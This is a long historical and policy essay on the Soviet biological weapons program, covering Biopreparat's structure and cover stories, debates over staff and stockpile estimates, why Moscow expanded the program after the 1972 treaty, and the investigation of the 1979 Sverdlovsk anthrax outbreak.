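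Biopreparat formally reported to civilian bodies, first the microbiological industry agency and then, from the mid-1980s, a ministry for medical and microbiological industries. But its first director was a major general, and Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, concludes that Biopreparat and the civilian ministries followed the 15th Directorate's instructions.

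Smithson divides the work as follows:

| Organization | Part in the program | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate | A dozen or so military institutes; testing, production and stockpiles | About 15,000 |
| Biopreparat | Just under 40 facilities for research, development and standby production | About 30,000 in weapons work |
| Agriculture ministry | Six facilities working on diseases of crops and livestock | About 10,000 |
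| Health ministry | About a dozen institutes looking for dangerous strains | No figure |
| Academy of Sciences | Five institutes doing research for the program | No figure |
| KGB | Security, surveillance of staff, and obtaining foreign strains | No figure |

Other ministries helped. The trade ministry secretly bought equipment and laboratory animals abroad, the interior ministry supplied prison labor for construction, and the justice ministry had special judges and lawyers for cases involving the facilities.

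### How big was it?

Smithson puts the whole program at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. She has visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than 100 of the scientists, but the staff totals depend heavily on Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's second-in-command in 1988 and left for the United States in 1992. Her sources for the totals include his memoir and Tucker's interview with him, *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union* (1999). GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) gives a figure of 60,000 and attributes it to Biopreparat's former deputy chief, who was Alibek. He had already given Congress the same figure in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998). These sources all repeat his estimate, so they do not confirm one another.

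The number of sites is also uncertain. Smithson's figures for the separate organizations add up to about 75 facilities, well above her total of 40 to 50. The smaller number probably leaves out institutes that contributed some research but did not work on weapons directly. Leitenberg also gives 40 to 50, plus the test site in the Aral Sea.

The estimate for Biopreparat itself has better support. Alibek told Congress that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, which he would have known from his job. Rimmington (2021), in *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, used documents from Russian archives and arrived at 30,000 to 40,000 people.

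It is less clear how many of them worked on weapons. Smithson counts roughly 30,000, nearly everyone in Alibek's total. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes a staff split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes, which would put the weapons staff closer to 15,000 or 20,000. The division is also somewhat artificial, since a technician who grew bacteria or bred monkeys might have served both purposes.

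A lower figure in American documents measures the expertise that remained after some institutes had lost as much as half their workforce. Those institutes had tried to keep their senior scientists while letting support staff go. An official at a Moscow center that paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research estimated that there were up to 5,000 senior scientists and another 10,000 people with relevant skills. GAO used the estimate to judge how much expertise hostile governments might hire. It is compatible with a much larger program ten years earlier.

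### The billion-dollar plan

No reliable figure exists for the program's total cost. The best-known figure is a billion dollars for a five-year plan, which Smithson says the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev approved in the winter of 1987. The plan was supposed to pay for new agents, two new production facilities and a greater capacity to make smallpox. This account also comes from Alibek.

A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year. The American program cost $36.4 million in 1969, or roughly $110 million in 1987 prices. But if the Soviet plan had to support 65,000 people, it would have provided only about $3,000 per person per year, including buildings and equipment. The sum makes more sense as money for new projects on top of the ordinary budget. The dollar conversion is also uncertain because the Soviet state set its own prices and exchange rate.

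Zilinskas's 2006 article seems to contradict the story altogether, saying that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the program back gradually. Leitenberg, citing Politburo documents, reports that from November 1986 the leadership was discussing a proposal to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the program, although the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The accounts would be consistent if Gorbachev agreed both to give up stored weapons and to pay for plants that could replace them, but the billion-dollar figure would still need better evidence than Alibek's recollection.

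### How far to trust Alibek

Alibek is most reliable on Biopreparat, which he helped run for four years. He admits in his memoir that he knew less about the other organizations. He had only indirect knowledge of two or three additional facilities belonging to the defense and agriculture ministries, and nobody told him about the KGB's facilities. His estimate for the entire program is therefore partly secondhand.

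He also had some reason to emphasize the danger. By 1998 he was working for an American research organization and urging Congress to support a new kind of medical defense against biological attack. This is a reason to look for other evidence when his numbers are especially large, though it does not mean he invented anything.

The quantity of agent is the most disputed point. Alibek testified that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague. According to Smithson, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much the country made, or could make, in a year.

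But Americans who later visited the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, found a building with ten fermenters, each four stories high, that could have produced about 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. Alibek, who had once directed the plant, gave the same tonnage over a slightly shorter period. The physical evidence supports his account of what Stepnogorsk could make, but it doesn't show how much agent the military was storing elsewhere.

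### How the cover worked

Biopreparat's factories made real pharmaceutical and veterinary products and sold them in the Soviet Union and abroad. By 1988 it controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. Outsiders therefore had little reason to be suspicious of the fermenters, laboratory animals and collections of dangerous bacteria at its sites.

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend." The public legend was that an institute did civilian research. If a local official became too curious, the staff could say the institute was secret because it was working on defenses against biological attack.

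This second story was believable because there was a real defensive program, called Problem 5. The health ministry's anti-plague institutes ran it, and their job was to protect the country from dangerous diseases, whether natural or not. Zilinskas found that Problem 5 scientists, except possibly some directors, did not know about the offensive program against people, code-named Ferment. Biopreparat's Ferment scientists knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover.

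The defensive scientists could help the weapons program without realizing it. They had orders to report any especially virulent strain they found in the field to Biopreparat and the military. In one case, KGB officers broke into a plague researcher's office safe and stole his handwritten notes. An institute in Vilnius, Lithuania, developed enzymes for genetic engineering, and according to Alibek and Handelman, its officials did not know that other laboratories were using the results to alter weapons agents.

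Inside the program, what people heard depended on their clearance. Smithson describes four levels:

1. New recruits, often from the best universities, took what looked like ordinary research jobs. Their superiors told them not to talk to scientists in neighboring laboratories.
2. Those who advanced learned that the work was secret and was meant to defend the country against an aggressive American weapons program.
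3. At the next level they learned that the work was offensive and heard about a few of the projects.
4. A smaller group received details of particular weapons and some of the connections between them.

Only the top staff could see the whole program. Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk, had about 4,200 employees, and about 30 of them held the special clearance for offensive work.

Zilinskas writes that most of the staff did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Probably nobody had told them, but many guessed. Smithson's interviewees had noticed the unusual security and the ban on discussing their work, and suspected the truth before anyone told them. One vomited within minutes of having those suspicions confirmed. Igor Domaradskij, who helped plan the research, thought only a very naive person could have failed to see what it was for.

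The cover held partly because people who guessed what it hid could do little about it. Many worked in remote closed cities that did not appear on maps, although Biopreparat also had institutes in Moscow and Leningrad. The KGB watched the staff constantly and allowed only a handful of trusted scientists to travel abroad. Censors controlled the newspapers, and the program had its own courts to handle its legal affairs. The work also brought good pay, access to special shops and better vacations. Smithson reports that many of the scientists objected to the work but thought quitting would ruin them.

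Alibek was a colonel but never wore his uniform. He carried two versions of his internal passport, one with his military rank and a false one that described him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat.

### What the program produced

Biopreparat's scientists made several disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics and developed at least one strain that could overcome a vaccine. They also tried to combine features of different organisms and to make infections harder to diagnose. Western visitors later found that the laboratories often lacked the best equipment, and were both impressed and appalled by what the staff had managed to do.

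Few of the most novel agents got beyond the laboratory. Leitenberg says that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, but that its stockpiles still held only traditional strains without genetic modification. Smithson, however, reports that the military was producing antibiotic-resistant plague every year. Both could be true, because scientists had been selecting resistant bacteria by older methods long before genetic engineering. The Soviet economy collapsed in 1991 before the program could put its most unusual agents into production.

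The program's other main achievement was the ability to make large amounts of agent quickly. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight standby plants, which did other work in peacetime or sat in reserve. If the leadership expected a major war, it could order them to switch to weapons. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year. The program periodically tested the plants' readiness to do this.

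Keeping plants on standby made it easier for the Soviet Union to hide a banned arsenal. The plants needed only relatively small stores of living organisms until they were ordered to start production, and in the meantime the government could say they had a peaceful purpose. But they could contribute little to a war that began without much warning.

### Was there a plan to use the weapons?

According to Alibek, the Soviet military planned to use the most lethal agents against distant, "strategic" targets such as enemy cities. It planned to use agents that mainly disabled people against "operational" targets, meaning ports, reserves and supply centers well behind the front. It did not intend to use biological weapons on the battlefield itself.

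Leitenberg finds that the Soviet military had spray tanks for medium-range bombers and bombs that scattered bomblets. Neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so he concludes that the weapons must have been meant for Europe and the surrounding region, or for China.

Alibek describes a meeting in early 1988 at which three colonels asked how long it would take to prepare biological agents for the SS-18, a missile that could reach American cities. He calculated ten to fourteen days. Smithson treats the meeting as a decision to put smallpox and plague on the missile, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The meeting may well have taken place, but it would show only that officers were planning such a weapon.

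Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked former scientists how the military expected to use what the scientists were making. Many named China as the target, and others suggested attacks on the survivors of a nuclear war. Zilinskas treats these answers as educated guesses because none of the scientists had the clearance to know.

Secrecy also made the arsenal less useful. A government can deter an attack only with weapons that its enemies believe it has, and after 1972 Moscow had to deny having any. The main military purpose left was surprise use in a war, which would have required close cooperation between the scientists and the forces delivering the agents. Yet Alibek recalled that his colleagues paid little attention to deployment. He had worked for thirteen years at the program's laboratories and one at its headquarters before the meeting about the SS-18, where he first met someone from the unit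 responsible for arming bombers and missiles with Biopreparat's products.

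## Why did the Soviet Union expand its program as the United States stopped?

The Soviet leadership decided to expand its program while the United States was dismantling its own. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, so the Soviet Union was already acting in bad faith when it signed the BWC in April 1972.

The evidence about motives is thin. The 1971 decree and the discussions behind it are still secret. Leitenberg has used Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006, but these cover only 1986 to 1992. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas admit that they could not definitively settle why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

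The order of events helps to narrow down the possibilities:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | A secret Soviet decree calls for preparations to match the American program |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| 1970 or early 1971 | The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly urges the Central Committee to apply the new biology to weapons |
| March 1971 | Soviet diplomats propose a treaty banning only biological weapons and toxins |
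| Mid-1971 | American officials shut down a deception operation that had told Moscow the US program was continuing |
| End of 1971 | The Soviet leadership approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Both countries sign the treaty |
| August 1972 | The Soviet health minister visits former American weapons laboratories |

The health minister was unimpressed after his visit, but the visit cannot have caused the decision, because the leadership had already made it. The Soviet Union also proposed its own version of the ban about nine months before it approved the program that would violate the ban.

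### A biologist who needed a weapon

Most of the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed credited Ovchinnikov with getting the program approved. He was a gifted protein chemist and an even more successful politician. He joined the Communist Party at 28 and took charge of a laboratory in 1967. In 1970, in his mid-thirties, he won the Lenin Prize and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences, honors that required the Politburo's approval. He soon became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, and he also advised the Military-Industrial Commission. One of his former students said he had impressed Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, with his imagination and knowledge.

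Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology. Lysenko's influence had left Soviet molecular biology far behind, and a few well-informed scientists could see the gap widening. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's at the Academy, remembered reading a paper in *Nature* in November 1969 on isolating a group of bacterial genes. He also noticed that the US Congress had set aside $10 million for genetics research. Both were signs of progress in civilian science. Ovchinnikov was asking the state to invest in a technology that barely existed, since the breakthroughs in combining DNA from different organisms came in 1972 and 1973.

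The account of Ovchinnikov's memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik never read the memorandum but learned what was in it from friends at the Academy. According to him, Ovchinnikov told the Central Committee that national defense required using modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons, and that this would take a long commitment and a great deal of money. Ovchinnikov reportedly modeled the document on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons program.

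Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal, but several scientists he interviewed said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and direct funds to scientists he favored. Carus (2014), reviewing the 2012 history, similarly concludes that Soviet biologists used the military's interest to revive a field that Stalin's politics had devastated.

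The Soviet leaders' later decisions fit this explanation. In 1971 they made biotechnology a civilian and military priority, and the institute Ovchinnikov directed eventually took part in the secret program. A later director of the institute has praised Ovchinnikov for persuading the country's leaders, though the director described the subject as "biosecurity."

Scientific ambition explains well why the program emphasized genetic engineering and why it began just as Western biology was starting to advance rapidly. It explains the factories much less well. A biologist who wanted modern laboratories had no need for standby plants that could make thousands of tons of ordinary anthrax, so somebody in the armed forces must have wanted them.

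Ovchinnikov's argument also depended on an American threat. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably warned officials that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to create deadlier germs. Nixon had just announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, so the warning would persuade only people who doubted the announcement or could not risk believing it.

### A general with a program to defend

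General Smirnov, who ran the military's biological work, had good reason to welcome Ovchinnikov's proposal. He was defending a stagnating program against officers who wanted to stop it because they preferred nuclear weapons and complained that his institutes were not "solving problems." Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's announcement may at first have strengthened these officers' case.

Smirnov was difficult to overrule. During the Second World War he had organized the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov under almost continuous bombing, and Stalin said he had saved an entire army. Domaradskij, the Biopreparat scientist, called him "our apologist for biological warfare." The new biology let Smirnov answer his critics by blaming the program's poor results on outdated methods and promising something better.

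The political leaders were unlikely to examine that promise closely. Andrian Danilevich, a senior officer of the General Staff, which planned for the Soviet armed forces, told American researchers in the early 1990s that Brezhnev let the defense minister decide what the military needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at the Academy of Sciences, said the military both defined the threats and chose the weapons to meet them. This arrangement gave officers little reason to report that a threat had gone away.

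These interviews also describe a military that habitually copied American technology. The General Staff followed the United States in missile accuracy, multiple warheads, early warning and other fields, and Zilinskas thinks it would have done the same with biotechnology.

But Zilinskas is arguing by analogy, applying what the interviewees said about missiles to a much more secret subject. About 90 percent of the information in the interviews concerned nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two published volumes. Most of the interviewees probably knew nothing about the biological program.

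He is also unclear about who made the final decision, concluding at one point that the Politburo left it to the General Staff and at another that the Politburo decided. Both may have been involved, with Brezhnev approving the new biology in general terms and the military working out what to build. When the general secretary had made it known that he favored something, Soviet officials would say "there is an opinion" and then carry it out without asking questions.

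Smirnov's interests explain the program's survival better than its size. He could have protected his institutes with a modest research project, but the government created Biopreparat instead. Soviet leaders would have done this only if they thought that biological weapons were worth having, or that they could not risk being without them.

### Did Moscow believe the United States had stopped?

All the former Soviet program scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended compulsory briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The KGB said the Americans had closed or converted their military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was itself hiding its weapons work in roughly this way, through Biopreparat.

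The United States tried to show that it had stopped. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found no sign that Washington had discussed the renunciation with Moscow beforehand. But afterward the United States destroyed its weapons amid wide press coverage and invited the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, to see a converted site.

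Petrovsky and three other officials visited Fort Detrick in August 1972. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and according to Nicholas Wade, who reported on the visit for *Science*, the building looked much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky later complained that the visit had been superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because his hosts had shown him a biological weapons laboratory and said it was closed, but he could not have learned from the building whether the same research was going on somewhere else.

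His complaint is still weak evidence that he sincerely doubted the Americans. His ministry took part in the Soviet program, though it is not clear how much he knew about that. If he was helping to hide the program, he had good reason to cast doubt on the Americans' honesty.

Sergei Rogov, who directed the Moscow institute that studies the United States, later told interviewers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances about biological weapons, no matter what Washington did to prove them. Rogov was a civilian scholar speaking in retrospect, but his opinion fits how Soviet officers read American publications. In 1970, an American army journal for senior officers ran a lead article about "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only populations without a natural defense against them. A Soviet military journal would have printed such an article only with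 official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers assumed the same of the American journal.

In 1977, two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Pentagon had been working on "genetic weapons" for a long time. They cited budget documents from 1963 and 1970 that described research on altering bacteria, including work to make plague resistant to antibiotics. Their article appeared too late to influence the 1971 decision, and the research they described had begun before Nixon's announcement. But the article shows that a Soviet officer looking for signs of an American program could find some in public documents.

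Zilinskas is confident that the heads of the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, could see raw reports showing that the United States really had given up its offensive program. But they did not necessarily pass those reports on. The GRU had a record of giving the General Staff exaggerated figures on American forces, which the General Staff used to get money from the Politburo.

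Alibek eventually concluded that he and his colleagues had been gullible. In a passage of his memoir quoted by The New York Review of Books, he says he came to believe that the most senior officials must have known the truth. He is guessing, because he was not present when they made the decision. But Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program between 1971 and 1992. If Soviet leaders were expanding their own program only because they feared an American one, that failure should have reassured them.

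Many of the scientists and some of the officers probably did not believe that the United States had ended its program. It is much harder to show that the people at the top shared this disbelief. They may have found the story of a hidden American program useful without believing it.

### The messages that American intelligence sent

Some of the false information about a continuing American program came from the United States. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army deliberately misled Soviet intelligence about American research on chemical and biological weapons. Leitenberg reports that after November 1969 they also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. The rest of the government did not know about the operation. The National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency discovered it in early 1971, and it ended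 by the middle of that year.

Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified Dmitri Polyakov as one of the channels. Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the United States for nearly 25 years, according to the journalist Erin Blakemore. He could mislead his own service by reporting false information from the Americans as if he had collected it himself. Garthoff links the messages to a Soviet decision in January 1973 to step up work on biological weapons.

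The dates do not fit that link very well. If the operation ended in mid-1971, the leadership acted about eighteen months later, and it had approved the expansion in the meantime. The false messages more likely influenced the 1971 decision, because they reached Moscow in 1970 and early 1971, when Ovchinnikov was making his proposal and Smirnov needed evidence that the Americans were still at work.

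Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book and thought it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. The Bangor Daily News quoted them as writing that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program. The newspaper was firmer in its own paraphrase, reporting that Soviet officials appeared to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was doing so.

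In 2014, however, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the program. The two positions are compatible if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the military wanted but not whether the Soviet Union would have a program. The Central Committee papers never mention the American messages, but the earliest dates from fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence.

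In a separate operation, the FBI arranged in 1959 for a US Army sergeant named Cassidy to meet a Soviet naval attaché, and Cassidy worked as a double agent for the next two decades. He gave his Soviet handlers false information about a large American chemical weapons program, partly to draw their chemists into fruitless research. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's account of a conference where Garthoff said the operation may have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier chemical and biological agents. But the material Cassidy is known to have passed on concerned nerve gas, so the operation is poor evidence about the biological program.

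If the false messages did enlarge the Soviet program, Soviet officials would have been responding to a report that the United States had continued its own program, not to American restraint.

### The attraction of being the only one

Another possibility is that Soviet leaders believed Nixon and saw an opportunity. The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that they seized on the treaty as a chance to acquire a monopoly. According to Smithson, Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director for much of its history, reportedly regarded biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost "pennies on the dollar" compared with other arms.

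In Zilinskas's reconstruction of the military argument, the General Staff thought around 1970 that the United States was ahead in missile quality, multiple warheads and systems for controlling nuclear forces. The General Staff also expected a war between the two countries to become a full nuclear exchange, which would leave the Soviet Union in worse condition than the United States. Spreading a contagious disease among the American survivors might reduce that disadvantage. An enemy who did not know about the weapon would not have prepared vaccines or treatments for it.

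Brezhnev's general policy was compatible with such a program. He is quoted as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union needed Western credit, agriculture and technology for the time being. He said it would meanwhile continue its "massive military programs", and by the mid-1980s could return to a more aggressive foreign policy. But he was answering colleagues who opposed détente, so he had good reason to sound tough, and he did not mention biological weapons in the quoted remarks.

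The Soviet Union could also have wanted an advantage over China. In 1966, an estimated two million Chinese gathered along the Soviet border to support their country's territorial claims. Soviet and Chinese troops fought there in 1969, and over the following year Soviet officials asked Americans how the United States would react to an attack on China. Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. A weapon that could kill large numbers of people cheaply would have appealed to planners worried about China's population, whatever the United States did with its own program.

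The treaty negotiations fit poorly with the monopoly theory. If Soviet leaders wanted everyone else to disarm while they continued in secret, they should have accepted the British proposal as soon as Nixon supported it. Instead they held out until March 1971. Bidgood and Revill cite an American diplomatic cable from August 1970 that reported signs that the Soviet position would change. Some officials may have recognized the opportunity for a monopoly by then. But the diplomats may have changed course to help the nuclear talks, without knowing about Ovchinnikov's proposal.

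It is also odd that so little evidence has emerged about how the Soviet Union would have used its advantage. Carus notes that almost nothing is known about the weapons' military role, and he finds it hard to believe that such an enormous program had only the limited means of delivery that researchers have identified. The missing plans may be in the Defense Ministry's closed archives. Until somebody can read them, the main evidence that Moscow was exploiting American restraint is that it was in a position to do so.

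### If the United States had carried on

If Nixon had taken the Joint Chiefs' advice and kept the American program, most of the pressures for a larger Soviet program would have remained. Western biologists would still have learned to combine genes, Ovchinnikov would still have wanted laboratories, and the Soviet Union would still have faced a hostile and populous China. Smirnov would have found it easier to argue for the program, because his critics could not have pointed out that the Americans had given up biological weapons, and he could have cited the real American program in Maryland instead of rumors of a hidden one.

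The program's earlier history supports the same conclusion. Leitenberg notes that no other country had a biological weapons program when the Soviet Union started its own in 1928, so it did not need a rival's example to begin. Later, American work encouraged Moscow to do more. Some of the program's former scientists thought the greatest influence on its expansion in the 1950s was the work of Theodor Rosebury, an American who had taken part in the US wartime program and published a book and an article about biological warfare soon afterward. The 1967 decree was also a response to American work.

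Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison, because Nixon kept the American chemical arsenal. According to Danilevich, the Soviet military thought chemical weapons had lost most of their importance once it had nuclear ones. But it would not concede superiority to the United States, so it matched the American weapons and means of delivery and built up an arsenal of thousands of tons. It might well have reacted the same way if the American biological program had continued.

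It would also have given Soviet scientists more to copy. Leitenberg found that almost every line of research in the later Soviet program followed something visible in the American program before 1969. The Pentagon published technical details of its bomblets in 1962 and 1972, and at least one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design. Meselson had warned Kissinger about this danger, though he was thinking mostly of poorer countries. The 1972 release shows that ending the program did not immediately stop the disclosures, but the United States was no longer producing new designs that could be disclosed.

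Keeping the American biological weapons program might have limited the Soviet one in a few ways. Without the renunciation, the two countries would probably not have agreed on a treaty in 1972, and the Soviet Union would have had no prospect of a monopoly. A biological attack on the United States might have seemed less attractive if the Americans could reply in kind, although they could already reply with nuclear weapons. The United States could also have traded away its arsenal in a later agreement, but Moscow was refusing on-site inspections at the time, so such an agreement would have been about as difficult to verify as the one the two countries signed.

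Without a treaty, the Soviet program would have changed more in form than in purpose. The Soviet government could legally have expanded its military institutes, and might not have needed Biopreparat's elaborate disguise. But it was already hiding weapons capacity in civilian plants before the treaty, so some of the deception would probably have happened anyway.

The Soviet program would therefore probably have grown even if the United States had continued its own. There is no good way to tell whether it would have become larger or smaller than it did.

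### How much did American restraint contribute?

People who cite this episode as a warning often merge three claims: that American restraint failed to prevent the Soviet expansion, that it caused the expansion, and that it made the Soviet weapons more valuable. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The Soviet Union built more biological weapons after the United States gave up its own, so a country cannot generally be confident that a rival will follow its good example. The American decision did influence Soviet diplomacy, and Bidgood and Revill credit it with helping to bring about the treaty. Moscow reciprocated by signing the treaty, but it did not change what its scientists were doing.

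The claim that American restraint caused the expansion has little support. It implies that Soviet leaders would have chosen a smaller program if the United States had kept its own, and the 1967 decree suggests otherwise. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the justification given inside the program. The KGB told scientists that the Americans were still working on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up, not that the Americans had stopped and given it a chance to get ahead. If the American program had actually continued, the case for keeping up would have been at least as strong.

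It is more plausible that American restraint made the Soviet weapons more valuable. A surprise attack is more effective against a country that has stopped thinking about one, and only the Soviet Union would have had such weapons ready in a war between the two. Soviet planners may have counted this in the program's favor, in which case restraint could have contributed something to its size, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The United States also kept its nuclear deterrent and some defensive research, so it still had some answer to an attack. A stockpile of anthrax at Pine Bluff would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox, and much of the added value came from Soviet secrecy rather than from the absence of an American arsenal.

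## How was the program exposed, and what happened afterwards?

For most of the 1970s, Western governments could do little more than guess about the Soviet program, and they started from a reassuring estimate. According to Smithson, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed in 1969 that Soviet officers were skeptical of biological weapons because the effects were slow and hard to predict and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them. The agency thought the Soviet Union had some ability to retaliate with biological weapons, and that Warsaw Pact commanders might get permission to use them during a retreat. But it expected political considerations to "weigh very heavily" against Soviet first use.

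Smithson considers this estimate badly wrong, because Soviet doctrine called for using biological weapons alongside nuclear ones in a total war. But much of what she reports about that doctrine dates from the late 1980s. The CIA may have been roughly right about 1969, when the program was stagnating. Its estimate became outdated when the program expanded in 1971, and American analysts apparently missed the change.

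Satellites were little help in exposing the program because, as Smithson notes, biological weapons plants have few features visible from outside. The program also got most of its supplies within the Soviet Union, so there were few foreign purchases to trace. American intelligence suspected some sites, including one in Sverdlovsk, but photographs could not show what the staff were making there.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

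In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, died of anthrax. The city contained Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. People from the Soviet program later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter at the facility's anthrax plant.

The news took six months to reach the West. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first public report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which in October 1979 mentioned a germ accident but gave no details. That month the CIA considered an accident at a weapons facility one possible explanation for the rumors, but said it had too little evidence to allege "unlawful storage" of an agent.

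Early in 1980 the newspaper published a fuller account, describing an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. The analysts could make use of the images only after emigrants had told them where and when to look.

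In March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency assembled the accounts of four Soviet informants. The most important informant was a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims. The symptoms did not fit anthrax caught by eating bad meat or through a cut in the skin. A CIA memorandum from about the same time called the evidence for a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling."

Some of that evidence was wrong. The death toll was far below a thousand, and a missing filter, rather than an explosion, seems to have caused the release. The CIA thought it significant that the Soviet military had handled the outbreak almost alone, but later investigators found that civilians ran the medical response and soldiers took little or no part. The agencies were right about the main point, but their errors gave skeptics good reason to distrust them.

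### Why some scientists believed the Soviet story

Soviet officials said people had eaten meat from infected animals. In March 1980 the state news agency Tass accused Washington of inventing the germ weapons story to speed up the arms race. Moscow refused to let investigators into Sverdlovsk, which was closed to foreigners. In 1988 two Soviet physicians toured the United States with figures for 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. They reported 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

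Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger in 1969, arranged their meetings and called their explanation "completely plausible." He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He was familiar with the dispute, since the CIA had asked him to review its case years earlier.

The story drew on real events. Anthrax had been present in the region since before the Russian Revolution. Sheep and cattle south of Sverdlovsk had died of it that April, and veterinarians had reported those deaths before doctors reported any human ones. An American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

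The timing of the deaths was also hard to explain. People kept falling ill for about six weeks, but limited data suggested that inhaled anthrax makes a person sick within two to six days. A cloud released on a single day seemed unable to cause such a long epidemic. American analysts therefore suggested that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle contaminated by the same release. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal cases in the intelligence reports, which made him doubt the sources altogether.

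He also had reason to doubt the agencies. In the same years, the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain." Investigations, some involving Meselson, found no support for the charge.

Other scientists pointed out that an accident would not by itself prove a treaty violation, because the BWC allows research on anthrax for defense. Intelligence analysts were willing to infer a weapons program from a pattern of clues, while the scientists wanted data they could check. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the only detailed data the scientists could get came from the Soviet government.

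### How investigators found the source

Articles in the Russian press began to question the meat story in 1990. After the Soviet Union fell, Meselson finally got permission to visit. He took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

The team started with a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and survivors or their families in nine other cases, to learn where each patient had lived and worked.

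They then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients, including some survivors, during the first week of April. Sixty of these locations fell within a strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away.

The schedules of five victims date the release to Monday, April 2. These victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 starting that day. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of the day, which it seldom did during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later.

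The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Older experiments on monkeys explained the late cases, because they showed that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease, especially after a small dose. If all the victims in Sverdlovsk inhaled spores on April 2, the longest incubation in a fatal case was 43 days. Inhalation could therefore explain the cases without the contaminated meat that appeared in both the Soviet and American accounts.

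The study counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. It left out three people on the official list because re-examination of their autopsy specimens did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and it added one unidentified man. The true number of survivors may be higher, because the KGB had taken many records.

The amount released is much less certain. Meselson and colleagues estimated it from deaths at a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometers downwind, where about 2 percent of the workers died. If people vary widely in their susceptibility, as monkeys did in a large experiment, an average dose of about nine spores could have killed that many, and the release would have been a few milligrams. Under other assumptions, the estimate was nearly a gram.

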